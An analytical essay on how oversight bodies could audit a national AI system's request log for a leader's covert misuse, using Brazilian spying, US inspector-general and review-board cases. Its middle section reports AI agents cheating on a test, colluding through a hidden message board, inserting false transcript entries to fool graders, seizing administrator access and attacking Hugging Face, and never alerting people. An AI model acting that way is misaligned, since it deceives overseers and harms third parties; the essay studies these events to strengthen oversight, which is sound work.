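Even at one query each, the 1,800 targets in The Brazilian Report's *Bolsonaro administration spied on 1,800 opponents, investigators say* would account for about 6% of all the queries, compared with one request in 25,000 in the invented log. The wider spying operation targeted four Supreme Court judges, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Inquérito sobre a 'Abin paralela' completa um ano sem definição na PGR*, which adds that the system reportedly also gathered information on two former presidents of the lower house. Other targets included journalists and civil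 servants. Bolsonaro and Ramagem have denied that a parallel structure existed inside the agency.

The records could not have shown what most queries were for. Operators reportedly needed no official authorisation and followed no set procedure, according to the complaints described by Congresso em Foco, a Brazilian politics site. Investigators had to work out the purpose from other evidence, and they combined several kinds:

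- The police matched usernames in the system, such as "EQ. 15", to individual officers, as A Gazeta do Acre (2024) reports.
- The federal comptroller's office compared the number of queries during the 2020 election period with the number at other times. The police took the difference as a sign that the group had stepped up its work for the election, according to Congresso em Foco.
- The comptroller's office also traced a printout to Ramagem. It listed police inquiries into election offences in the state of Rio de Janeiro, with each suspect's name, political office and party, and the police suspected that he had printed it for politicians.
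- The government was supposed to use FirstMile during a federal security operation in Rio de Janeiro, but much of the illegal monitoring took place in Brasília, the capital, as The Brazilian Report notes.

The police then separated the episodes they considered unconnected to normal intelligence work, according to Folhapress' *PGR pede a Moraes envio do inquérito da 'Abin paralela'* (2026). Every item on the list has an equivalent in an AGI log: named users, a calendar of political events, the destination of results, and a stated purpose to compare with actual use.

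But nobody discovered the project by reading the records. The police inquiry began after the newspaper O Globo revealed in March 2023 that the agency had bought and used FirstMile. By then, the agency had not used it for nearly two years and Bolsonaro had left office. The investigators already knew which tool to examine and roughly what to look for. Each query was also an act of surveillance, so an opponent's phone number was already a strong lead, which a request for a judge's speeches would not be.

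The legal outcome took longer still. In October 2023 the police arrested two agents, and the Supreme Court suspended the agency's third-ranking official, as Brasil de Fato reported. In June 2025 the police finished their report and formally accused 36 people, including Ramagem and Bolsonaro's son Carlos. Correio Braziliense's *PF coloca Bolsonaro no centro da Abin paralela* (2025) says the report named Bolsonaro and Carlos as the scheme's leaders. The police left Bolsonaro off the list of accused because he already faced a charge of criminal organisation in the case about his attempted coup.

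In that other case, the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro and Ramagem, and in October 2025 it also convicted an army sergeant and a police officer who had worked for Ramagem at the agency. The prosecutor-general described the misuse of the intelligence service as an important step in Bolsonaro's authoritarian project.

For the same reason, Justice Alexandre de Moraes closed the separate spying accusations against Bolsonaro and Ramagem in July 2026. He sent the case against Carlos Bolsonaro and others to a lower federal court, which could order further investigation (Souza, 2026, *Moraes envia ação contra Carlos Bolsonaro na Abin Paralela ao TRF-1*). More than five years after the last query, prosecutors had still not charged the remaining suspects over the spying.

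### The cost of a false accusation

In June 2026, while the prosecutor-general was still considering the case, an association of Abin's professional staff complained that the agency was paying suspended officers in full and could not use them. Managers whom the police had accused of obstruction remained in command, with access to sensitive information and possible influence over witnesses. Brasil 247's *Inquérito da Abin Paralela completa um ano sem decisão da PGR* (2026) reports that the law gave the prosecutor-general 15 days to decide, but a year had passed without a decision. The comptroller's office had also opened disciplinary cases against some officers whom the police had not accused. Any of these people who were innocent faced much the same consequences as the guilty while they waited.

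The invented case has at least five offices full of such people, most of whom did their jobs. An analyst who wrote an honest note about judicial ethics could find her name in a report about blackmail. Liao and colleagues warn that a search may join unrelated questions into something that only appears harmful. Similarly, Pramod and colleagues found that, with most of the AI models they tried, monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step and the user got nothing harmful from it.

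A false accusation against the leader would do a different kind of damage. If the inspector general announced a week before the vote that the leader was collecting secrets about judges, the announcement alone could change the result. If the accusation then proved false, the leader would have a strong argument for abolishing the review, and the next inspector general would hesitate to report a true finding.

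A flag should therefore start a private inquiry that can end at any of several steps. The reviewer first checks whether one recorded authority covers the linked entries, which she can do from the index without opening a file. If none does, she asks the custodians to open those entries and reads what the system produced. She then questions the analysts, who can say who asked for the work, and finally the aide. The first two steps should rule out most false links before anyone outside the review body hears a name, although a log of this size could still produce more false links than the staff can check.

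She should also run the same search on people whom the leader has no reason to pressure, such as 20 judges on courts that will never hear the term-limit case. If six of them also have four marks from unrelated offices, the pattern is probably normal for this government, and she needs much better evidence about the first judge before she shows the file to anyone. If none of them do, she has reason to ask the aide for an explanation, and she should write down beforehand which documents would prove him innocent.

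## How much of the log a review body can read

Every search described so far ends with a person reading the results, and people read slowly. At 250 words a minute for eight hours, a reviewer gets through 120,000 words a day, or about 160,000 tokens. The invented AGI handles a trillion tokens a day, so keeping up with it would take

1,000,000,000,000 / 160,000 = 6,250,000

reviewers, more than the population of Norway.

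Even if better linking gave the reviewer the right 40 requests, they would come with 3.6 billion tokens of text, most of it written by agents for other agents. Reading it all would take her 22,500 working days, or about 90 years. She can read only the requests, the results and a few passages in between, and she needs a way to choose those passages.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose the review body randomly samples 2% of the million requests made in a quarter and reads only each request and its final result, at an assumed 2,000 tokens per pair. That comes to 20,000 requests and 40 million tokens, which four reviewers could read in a quarter.

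If *s* is the share of requests in the sample and *k* is the number of requests in the project, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With *s* = 0.02 and *k* = 40, this is 55%. The chance that it contains exactly *j* of them is

C(*k*, *j*) × *s*^*j* × (1 − *s*)^(*k* − *j*)

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* requests out of *k*. The sample has a 45% chance of containing none of the 40, a 36% chance of containing one and a 14% chance of containing two. That leaves less than 5% for three or more. For an even chance of three, the review body would have to sample one request in 15.

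A single request from the project provides almost no evidence. For example, the reviewer might sample the legal office's request for a judge's speeches, find nothing wrong with it and move on.

A state could afford to give the body 200 reviewers, enough to read every request and result. Each would read 5,000 entries, but on average only one reviewer in five would see anything from the project. No reviewer would see two of the project's entries side by side unless software had already put them together.

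It would be better to sample people. Suppose the index covers 250 judges and legislators, and the leader is compiling files on ten of them. If the review body draws 25 names at random, it has about a two in three chance of drawing at least one of the ten. It reads every entry about each person drawn, so it sees everything the offices obtained about any target among them. If each name brings up 220 entries, like the judge who withdrew in May, the review body reads 5,500 entries, about a quarter of the earlier sample. The leader can't predict which names will be drawn, and nobody can accuse the inspector general of choosing them to suit one side.

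### Why most flags would be wrong

Software can check every office instead of a sample, but it will flag some innocent ones. In the tests described in the previous section, Isak and Dressman's inventory caught 75% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3.6% of innocent histories. Half of the histories tested were attacks, whereas nearly every office in a government is innocent, so at the same error rates a larger share of the flags would be false.

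Let *r* be the share of guilty offices that the software flags, *f* the share of innocent ones it flags, and *p* the share of all offices that are guilty. The proportion of flags that are correct is

*r p* / ( *r p* + *f* (1 − *p*) )

If one office in 10,000 is guilty, *p* is 0.0001 and about 0.2% of flags, or one in 480, would identify a guilty office. In a state with 10,000 offices, the software would flag 360 innocent ones. Six reviewers who each cleared one flag a day would need 60 working days, roughly the length of the pressure-file project. There is also a one in four chance that the software would miss the guilty office.

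The 3.6% is uncertain because it rests on about six innocent histories flagged out of 168. A true rate from 1.5% to 7.5% would fit that result, and across that range between one in 200 and one in 1,000 flags would be correct. The test also contained no government work, for which the rate could be higher or lower.

The check for a single recorded authority, described earlier, would help a great deal. If it cleared 19 of every 20 innocent offices, 18 innocent offices would still be flagged, and about one in 25 of the remaining flags would be correct. The leader's staff could defeat the check by filing a plausible authority beforehand, so it works best against people who did not expect a review.

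### Watching only the offices near the leader

A much larger share of the flags will be right if the software watches fewer offices. Suppose it covers only the 20 through which the leader's wishes usually pass. If the leader is running a project and one of these offices is guilty, the software has a 75% chance of flagging it and will also flag 0.7 innocent offices on average, so about half the flags will be right. If there is only a one in five chance that the leader is running a project, about one flag in six will be right. A small staff could easily handle that, since most reviews would produce at most one false flag.

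The weakness is that the leader can see who is on the list. In the invented case, a list of offices near the leader might well omit tax policy and security vetting, which supplied the details of the judge's loans and family connections. The law could instead watch any office whose results reach the leader's personal staff. This rule would have covered all five offices, because all 40 results went to one aide. The aide could have avoided it by having the results sent to a friend in a ministry, though every extra person who handles them is another possible witness.

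The software would also have to pool the watched offices' requests, because no single office obtained more than one component of the judge's file.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In August 2026 three people tried to reconstruct a large hidden project run by AI agents, using the agents' records, and published an unusually frank account of the attempt. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures skill at exploiting software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that should have worked in isolation looked for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave one another notes in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents came to use this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the test's automated grader worked.

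OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The team had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and wrote. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The team used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

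GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, did most of the reading. It went through all the transcripts 12 times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour and rating what it found from 1 to 5. Other agents read the top-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote reports on them. The investigators then read the reports and a selection of the original text. The reports were well over a thousand pages long, perhaps four days' reading for one person. The team didn't have time to make much use of the results from three of the 12 searches.

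Wijk and colleagues call these AI analysts "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team expects that other errors remain, and thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them. They also say the work would have taken far longer without AI.

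#### Most of the evidence was missing at first

OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet addresses. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. The set probably held 25% to 30% of the relevant activity, allowing for missed matches.

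On the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler selection rule and chose transcripts in which the agent had used the board. It supplied nearly 1,200, some of which were already in the first set. The team traced 93 of 100 new randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a likely agent.

A review body could use the same test on a government. It would take finished work, such as 100 memos from ministry files, and look for each one's entry in the log it had received. If only a quarter of the memos have entries, then a search has gone wrong or someone is withholding entries. The test would not have helped with the pressure files, which the aide kept, but it would show whether the offices' ordinary work was reaching the log.

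#### False entries

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agents had inserted false entries about what they had done. They were trying to fool the automated grader, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. All the falsifications the team found were small and obvious tests.

The falsifications were obvious only to someone looking for them. An early search for deception missed them, and the investigators learned of them on the third visit. A dedicated search then found 96 but missed others, including one by the agent that had founded the board. The investigators also looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none, but could not rule them out.

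In its own technical report, OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one it gave the investigators. Either way, a hash tree would not have helped, though a second record that the agents could not reach might have exposed the false entries.

When OpenAI copied the board on July 20, agents had already obtained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered old messages, but they could not rule it out. A tamper-evident log, with hourly commitments held by a witness, would have let them check in minutes.

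The lack of a timestamp for each action also slowed the team. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the team had to find moments when an agent happened to see a clock and estimate everything in between.

### From the first message to understanding

The agents left their first message on May 12, and OpenAI did not understand what they had done until July 20. The dates below come from the technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

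| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the software store | Around this time, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the store | An alert led responders to the test and the board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
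| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders opened a security incident and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the board |
| July 7–8 | Set up a new board | Testing resumed |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert started an investigation |
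| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

Detection took 69 days if the project began with the first note. That starting point may be too harsh, because in May the agents were trying to get a missing file and had no plan to attack anyone. Counted from the new board on July 8, the delay was 12 days, still a week longer than the agents needed to finish.

OpenAI had records and alerts. One of its teams had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it again on June 27. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know the board existed or understand what it meant that agents were talking to one another. The fifth condition in the chain, that somebody understands what the linked entries mean together, failed inside a single company that had good reason to want the answer.

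A review body could fail in the same way if one reviewer noticed the tax-policy request, another noticed the vetting request, and each filed theirs as odd but harmless. The body should keep a single list of unexplained findings and require reviewers to search it before adding a new one.

The final connection came from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, which had also turned up OpenAI's server name.

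OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they should do well on it. The remit of Wijk and colleagues did not include confirming the technical report.

Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A company can pause an experiment, but an inspector general with 360 false flags could not suspend 360 government offices while she investigated the flags.

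### What carries over to a leader

A review body would also face a large volume of evidence without knowing in advance which parts matter. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026), and said that such agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". A search for the obvious signs found the agents directly involved in the break-in but missed most of the others that had contributed to it. A search of the leader's log for requests that mention leverage or blackmail would do even worse, because none of the 40 requests mentions either.

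In most other respects the investigators had an easier task than the reviewer of the pressure files. They knew that an attack had happened, who the victim was and roughly when. The agents had also gathered their messages in one place. At the height of the attack, about 60% of those messages concerned Hugging Face, while only one request in 25,000 in the invented log was relevant to the reviewer.

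Many of the agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then joined in. The leader's agents would be doing their assigned task, so they would have no such admission to write. Hugging Face could see that it had been robbed and had its own logs to compare, while a judge may never learn that a file on her exists.

The comparison may be most misleading about false entries. These agents had a few days to deceive a machine, while a leader's staff would have months to deceive the reviewer.

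Yet the reviewer has some advantages. The leader's project runs at human speed, over three months, while the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. She can also make the aide and the analysts in the five offices testify, and some of them may be glad to. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had locked it away.

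A reviewer should not count on the agents to alert her. Investigators who searched all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered telling a person what was going on, but none of those agents did.

### Using AI to read the log

Some inspectors general already use AI for part of their reading. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) describes tools that transcribe and summarise recorded meetings and interviews, partly to support audits and investigations. Reading the log of a national AGI would be a far larger job, and its size would depend on what the software reads.

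On their last visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues could process up to 400 million tokens a minute, or 576 billion a day. At that rate, they would have covered a little over half of the invented AGI's daily output. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, reading all of that output once would cost a million dollars a day. The requests and final results, without the agents' working text, come to only about 22 million tokens a day, which would cost about 22 dollars to read. The review body should therefore have AI read every request and result, and open the working text only for requests it has already linked.

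#### Errors that favour the suspect

Some of the AI analysts' mistakes favored the agents they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-sounding description. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

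An AI reviewer that clears any request someone has approved could do serious harm in a government. It might clear the tax-policy office because the leader's aide approved the request, even though the aide is the person under suspicion. The review body should tell its software which approvals count and exclude those from the leader's own staff.

Text in the log can also influence the software that reads it. OpenAI reports that some agents printed output designed to mislead the automated graders. The leader's staff could try something similar by filling their requests with references to legal clearance, so the software should treat every such claim as something to verify.

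#### A reviewer from the same supplier

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis even though copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They noticed no instance of the model misleading them, but they could not rule it out. They also needed OpenAI's help to use the model, because its cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis until OpenAI switched them off.

If the company that built a national AGI also supplied the reviewing model, the two might share blind spots. They might also share a hidden loyalty, if someone had trained one into both. Adding a second reviewing model from another company would help, but how much depends on how the review body combines the two reviewing models' verdicts. The table assumes that each reviewing model performs like the inventory, that their errors are independent, and that one office in 10,000 is guilty.

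| Rule for raising a flag | Chance of catching the guilty office | Innocent offices flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 75% | 360 | 1 in 480 |
| Either of two models | 94% | 707 | 1 in 755 |
| Both models | 56% | 13 | 1 in 24 |

It is optimistic to assume that the two models' errors are independent, because companies train their models on much of the same text. If both models made exactly the same errors, the second would add nothing. With a staff of six, the review body might start with the offices that both models flagged and work through the others as time allowed.

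#### A reviewer that answers to the leader

The national AGI would probably be the most capable reader of its own log, but the agency that runs it could compromise the review. The agency could change the reviewing instructions, substitute a weaker version of the AGI, or see which entries the inspector general had asked about. Seeing those requests might be enough for the agency to warn the aide.

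The review body should run a copy of a reviewing model on its own machines. It should record the model's fingerprint and the instructions it gives the model, so that a later inspector can rerun the review and check whether the answer is the same. The body is probably better off with a somewhat less capable model that it controls than with a better one controlled by the leader.

The review body also needs to know how often the model misses something. Rereading entries that the model dismissed is a poor way to find out, because with 40 guilty requests in a million, a person would have to read 25,000 entries at random to expect to find one. A better test is for staff to write 20 imitation split projects, insert them into a working copy of the log, and see how many the model links. If it links all 20, they can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 86% of projects like those. The leader's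 real project may be unlike anything the staff thought of.

### OpenAI's programme for oversight bodies

OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 18, 2026) argues that reviewers who work by hand cannot keep up with AI, and the arithmetic above supports this. The company promises the bodies that oversee democratic governments $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products over a year. It also plans to pilot tools that let authorised reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and tool use behind a government decision.

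The terms sensibly let participating institutions keep control of the evidence and findings, which only authorised officials would see. OpenAI also says it has no oversight role over governments and should not have one.

If all $5 million went on credits, it would pay for about 12 investigations like the one at OpenAI's offices, or for only five days of reading the invented AGI's full output at the assumed price. The money could instead pay for a good deal of training, which many oversight bodies may need first.

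OpenAI also sells to the agencies that these bodies oversee. It announced a pilot contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, 40 times the size of the oversight programme. More than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements, and OpenAI has extended eligibility to a public-sector workforce of about 23 million. If a million employees each made ten requests a day, they would make as many requests in under two and a half hours as the invented log records in three months.

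OpenAI acknowledges in its principles for national security work that powerful AI in the hands of any government "risks concentrating power". Even if OpenAI sincerely wants strong oversight, an inspector general would be unwise to depend on the company. Findings that embarrassed the agency could also embarrass its supplier, which would be providing the credits that paid for the review.

OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible". An oversight body that joins the programme should insist on this compatibility before it builds anything on the tools. It could accept the training, pay for its own computing, and run at least one of its two reviewing models on a system that OpenAI did not make.

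## Inspectors general and multi-party boards as reviewers

A reviewer's effectiveness depends on who appointed her, who can dismiss her, whose permission she needs to open the log, and who has to act on her report. Good software will not help her if she is fired for asking about what she finds in the log. Most of the evidence on this comes from the United States, which has relied on inspectors general for almost 50 years and whose president dismissed many of them in one night in 2025.

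### What an inspector general can demand

Congress set up the modern system of federal inspectors general in the Inspector General Act of 1978 to carry out "independent, objective audits, investigations, and inspections", a phrase quoted in *Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026). More than 70 inspectors general now hold posts created by statute. The president appoints 36 of them with the Senate's consent, according to *Trump Administration's Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities).

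An inspector general works inside an agency, under the general supervision of its head, who ordinarily may not stop an audit or investigation. The inspector can demand any record the agency holds, take statements under oath, and subpoena documents from people and companies outside the government. Agency staff who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs. Most inspectors general cannot compel anyone outside the agency to testify, so an official can often avoid questions by resigning.

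An inspector general reports to both the agency head and Congress. Twice a year the inspector general sends a report to the agency head, who has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may add comments but not change it. For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the agency head has seven days.

The secretary of defense can block an inspector general's inquiry that needs access to operational plans, intelligence or similar material if the secretary decides that national security requires it. The heads of the CIA and of the departments of Justice, Homeland Security and the Treasury have comparable powers. They have to give Congress their reasons, so a few committees learn of the block, but the inquiry still stops. These powers could cover almost everything in a national AGI's log.

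No inspector general covers the White House or the rest of the president's executive office. If the country in the invented case had copied the American rules, the inspector general of the agency that runs the AGI could read that agency's log and question its staff. Other inspectors general might cover the analysts in the five offices, but none would cover the aide who received all 40 results. A law on AGI review should therefore give the reviewer jurisdiction over everyone who sends the system a request or receives a result, wherever they work.

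### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, 18 according to Lawfare, and 19 according to The Daily Record's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026). The notice was a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. An inspector who kept her findings on the agency's network would have lost access to them.

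The law allowed the president to dismiss inspectors general, but since 2008 it had required him to give Congress 30 days' notice. According to Law & Crime, Trump cited only a loss of confidence when he removed inspectors general in his first term. Congress responded in 2022 by also requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons". When Trump dismissed inspectors general in January 2025, he gave neither notice nor such reasons. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that he had broken the law.

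She still refused to reinstate them. The president could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later, so she reasoned that they had lost only a month's work, which was not irreparable harm. Government Executive (2025) reported that she put off the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about removing members of independent commissions. The Court ruled in June 2026. In July, 18 months after the dismissals, Reyes was still telling the two sides how to prepare their requests for a final judgment.

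A notice period gives Congress a month to object, which might be enough time for a reviewer to hand over a file she had already finished. But there has so far been no penalty for skipping the notice, and a leader with an opposition vote due in the fourth month would willingly pay an inspector's salary for the rest of the year to remove her.

### The offices in 2026

At the end of 2025, 55% of the 38 inspector general posts that the president fills were vacant, according to CREW. The Daily Record reports that inspector general offices lost 16.6% of their staff between January 2025 and early 2026, a larger share than the government as a whole lost. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, inspectors general at Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports than their average for the same months of 2020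 to 2024.

Budget cuts can weaken inspectors general, much as dismissals can. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* compares the cuts President Trump has requested. He sought 28% cuts for the inspectors general at Interior and Justice, but only 2% at Health and Human Services and 6% at Defense, where he had recently appointed the inspectors. Four departments are too few to prove favouritism, but an inspector general would notice the pattern.

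Some of the replacements came from politics. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (2026), an August article reposted by the office of Rep. Huffman, describes one, a former Republican congressman who praised the president in public while attacking a Democratic governor. Cheryl Mason, the inspector general at Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she now audits, but her office still published the critical June 2026 review of the department's AI chat tools. A loyal inspector may still report honestly on a matter that does not threaten the president, so a good record on routine audits is weak evidence of what would happen to the 40 requests.

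Senate committees held hearings and votes on six more nominees in one week in early December, shortly before the Democrats were due to take the majority, according to *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026) in Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet with a satirical tone. Critics had asked for the vacancies to be filled, but the timing means that the president's party will have approved the people who watch his departments for the rest of his term.

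A committee of inspectors general handles complaints against other inspectors general. It received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigation reports, according to GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026). Most of the complaints were probably groundless or outside its remit. Still, an inspector general who quietly closed the inquiry into the pressure files would face little risk from the committee.

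### A board of five

A board makes it harder for the leader to remove or win over every reviewer. Suppose the legislature in the invented case sets up a board of five to review the AGI's log. The governing party's legislators name three members and the opposition's name two, much as American law often gives the president's party a bare majority. Each member serves a single six-year term, because a member who hopes for a second has a reason to please whoever grants it. The terms end in different years, so no leader can replace the whole board at once.

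The quorum is the number of members who must be present for the board to act. If it is four, two members can stop the board from acting by staying away. A quorum of two would prevent this, provided every member gets notice of the meeting. Members should also stay on until their successors take office, or the leader's party could empty the board by not naming replacements.

The board and its staff would have permanent access to the index and would apply to the custodians for the full text, under the three-of-five key described earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, suggests further safeguards for people who audit AI companies, including disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before moving from an auditor to a company it audits, or the reverse. A board could adopt both. Without a waiting period, a member could take a senior job in the leader's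 office the month after voting to close an inquiry.

#### Who may open an inquiry

The choice between majority rule and a right for any two members matters more than the rest of the design. To compare them, suppose a staff member brings the board a real lead. Each of the governing party's three members votes to open the log with a probability of 20%, and each of the opposition's two with a probability of 90%. The board also hears 20 false leads a year that would embarrass the leader. For those, the probabilities are 5% and 50%. If *X* is the number of votes from the governing party and *Y* the number from the opposition, a rule that requires *m* votes opens the log with probability

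P( *X* + *Y* ≥ *m* )

| Votes needed to open the log | Chance of opening it on the real lead | False leads opened in a year | Refusals needed to keep it shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 15.7 | 5 |
| Two | 90% | 6.5 | 4 |
| Three (majority) | 41% | 0.8 | 3 |
| Four | 9% | Almost none | 2 |

Letting any two members open the log, instead of requiring a majority, more than doubles the chance of opening it on the real lead, but adds about six pointless inquiries a year. These probabilities are invented, and they treat each vote as independent, which overstates how well majority rule works. If the leader tells the three to refuse every time and they obey, the board never opens the log under majority rule. Under the two-member rule, the two opposition members would still open it 81% of the time on these figures.

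A drawback is that two opposition members could open the log a week before an election to look for anything embarrassing, and read the government's negotiating plans in the process. The governing party's three members would have the same right, and could use it to find out which civil servants had asked the AGI whether an order was lawful. They could also open so many trivial inquiries that the staff had no time for the inquiry about the judges.

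The rules can limit speculative searches without giving the leader a veto. Two members could open only the entries that share a named person, recipient or event, after writing down their reason. To open others, they would need a third member's vote or a judge's permission. Each member could join, say, four two-member requests a year, so the opposition pair could make four inquiries. A leak would still do damage, so the custodians' record of openings should show which member read which entry.

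Minority rights of this kind exist in Germany and the United States. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. A 1928 American law entitles any seven members of the House oversight committee to information from an executive agency. In 2017 a group of Democrats used it to request records about the lease of a government building to Trump's hotel company. The agency refused, so the members sued. They won a ruling in 2020 that they could bring the case, but dropped it in 2023 before the Supreme Court could decide. A right to request records is much less useful to reviewers than already having a copy from the leader's agency.

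### Three bodies that review secret work

Several democracies have permanent reviewers with access to intelligence files. The staff and workload figures in the table are approximate.

| | US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Norway's EOS Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | President, with Senate consent; at most three of five members from one party | Prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister | Parliament elects all seven |
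| Term | Six years | Three years, renewable | Five years, renewable once |
| Staff | A few dozen at most | 50, plus about 15 judges | 20 to 30 |
| Work | Occasional long reports on counterterrorism programmes | Warrants, and inspections of more than 600 public bodies | Around 20 inspections a year, plus complaints |

The American board published its best-known report in 2014, about seven months after Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The board concluded, by a 3–2 vote along party lines, that the programme had no adequate legal basis. It also found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The bulk collection had been running for more than a decade, and the board had lacked a full-time chair until a month before the leak.

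In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, which left one member and no quorum. A district judge ruled for two of the three in May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The quorum rule helped the president, because removing three people stopped the board from issuing official reports. If the quorum had been one, the remaining member could have continued alone, though she was a Republican and might have chosen different subjects.

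The British commissioner is a senior judge, whom the prime minister can normally remove only if both Houses of Parliament agree. A judge in the commissioner's office must approve a minister's decision to issue a warrant for the most intrusive methods, and the office's inspectors later check how the agencies used those methods.

Even so, the inspectors missed a serious breach for years. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it had been storing intercepted data without proper controls on copying and deletion. Staff had known of the risks for some time. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held some of the data unlawfully since 2014, but did not cancel the warrants. The inspectors had mostly looked at how MI5 obtained and justified its warrants, so they had little reason to examine how it stored the data. A board that reads only the requests to the AGI could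 similarly miss what happens to the results.

Norway's committee has the access closest to what a log reviewer would need. Its staff search the security services' computer systems directly, without telling the services what they are looking for, so nobody can alter the files first. The foreign intelligence service may withhold some especially sensitive details, such as the identities of human sources.

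In December 2019 the committee reported to parliament that the Norwegian police security service had unlawfully collected and stored information about airline passengers. The committee can criticise but cannot give orders, so it depended on parliament and the government to act. That has worked reasonably well in Norway, where governments usually accept such criticism, but it doesn't show that a leader set on staying in office would accept it.

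Parliament elects the members from across the political spectrum, but sitting members of parliament cannot serve. This seems the best of the three arrangements to copy for a national AGI, because the leader appoints none of the reviewers and the reviewers have no votes in the legislature that a pressure file could influence.

### The FBI's searches of foreign-intelligence data

The nearest precedent for auditing a leader's requests may be the review of FBI searches in data collected under Section 702, a law that lets US agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The data include many messages to and from Americans. Until April 2024, FBI staff could search for an American's name if the search was reasonably likely to produce foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. Congress then barred searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions.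 After searches are run, Justice Department lawyers check samples and report breaches to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

An analyst once searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the grounds that a foreign power might be trying to influence the campaign. The lawyers concluded that only eight of the donors had strong enough links to foreign influence to justify a search. The court described the incident in an April 2022 opinion, and the public learned of it in May 2023. In October 2022, another employee searched for a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief. The court addressed that search in an opinion within six months, and the government published the opinion three months later.

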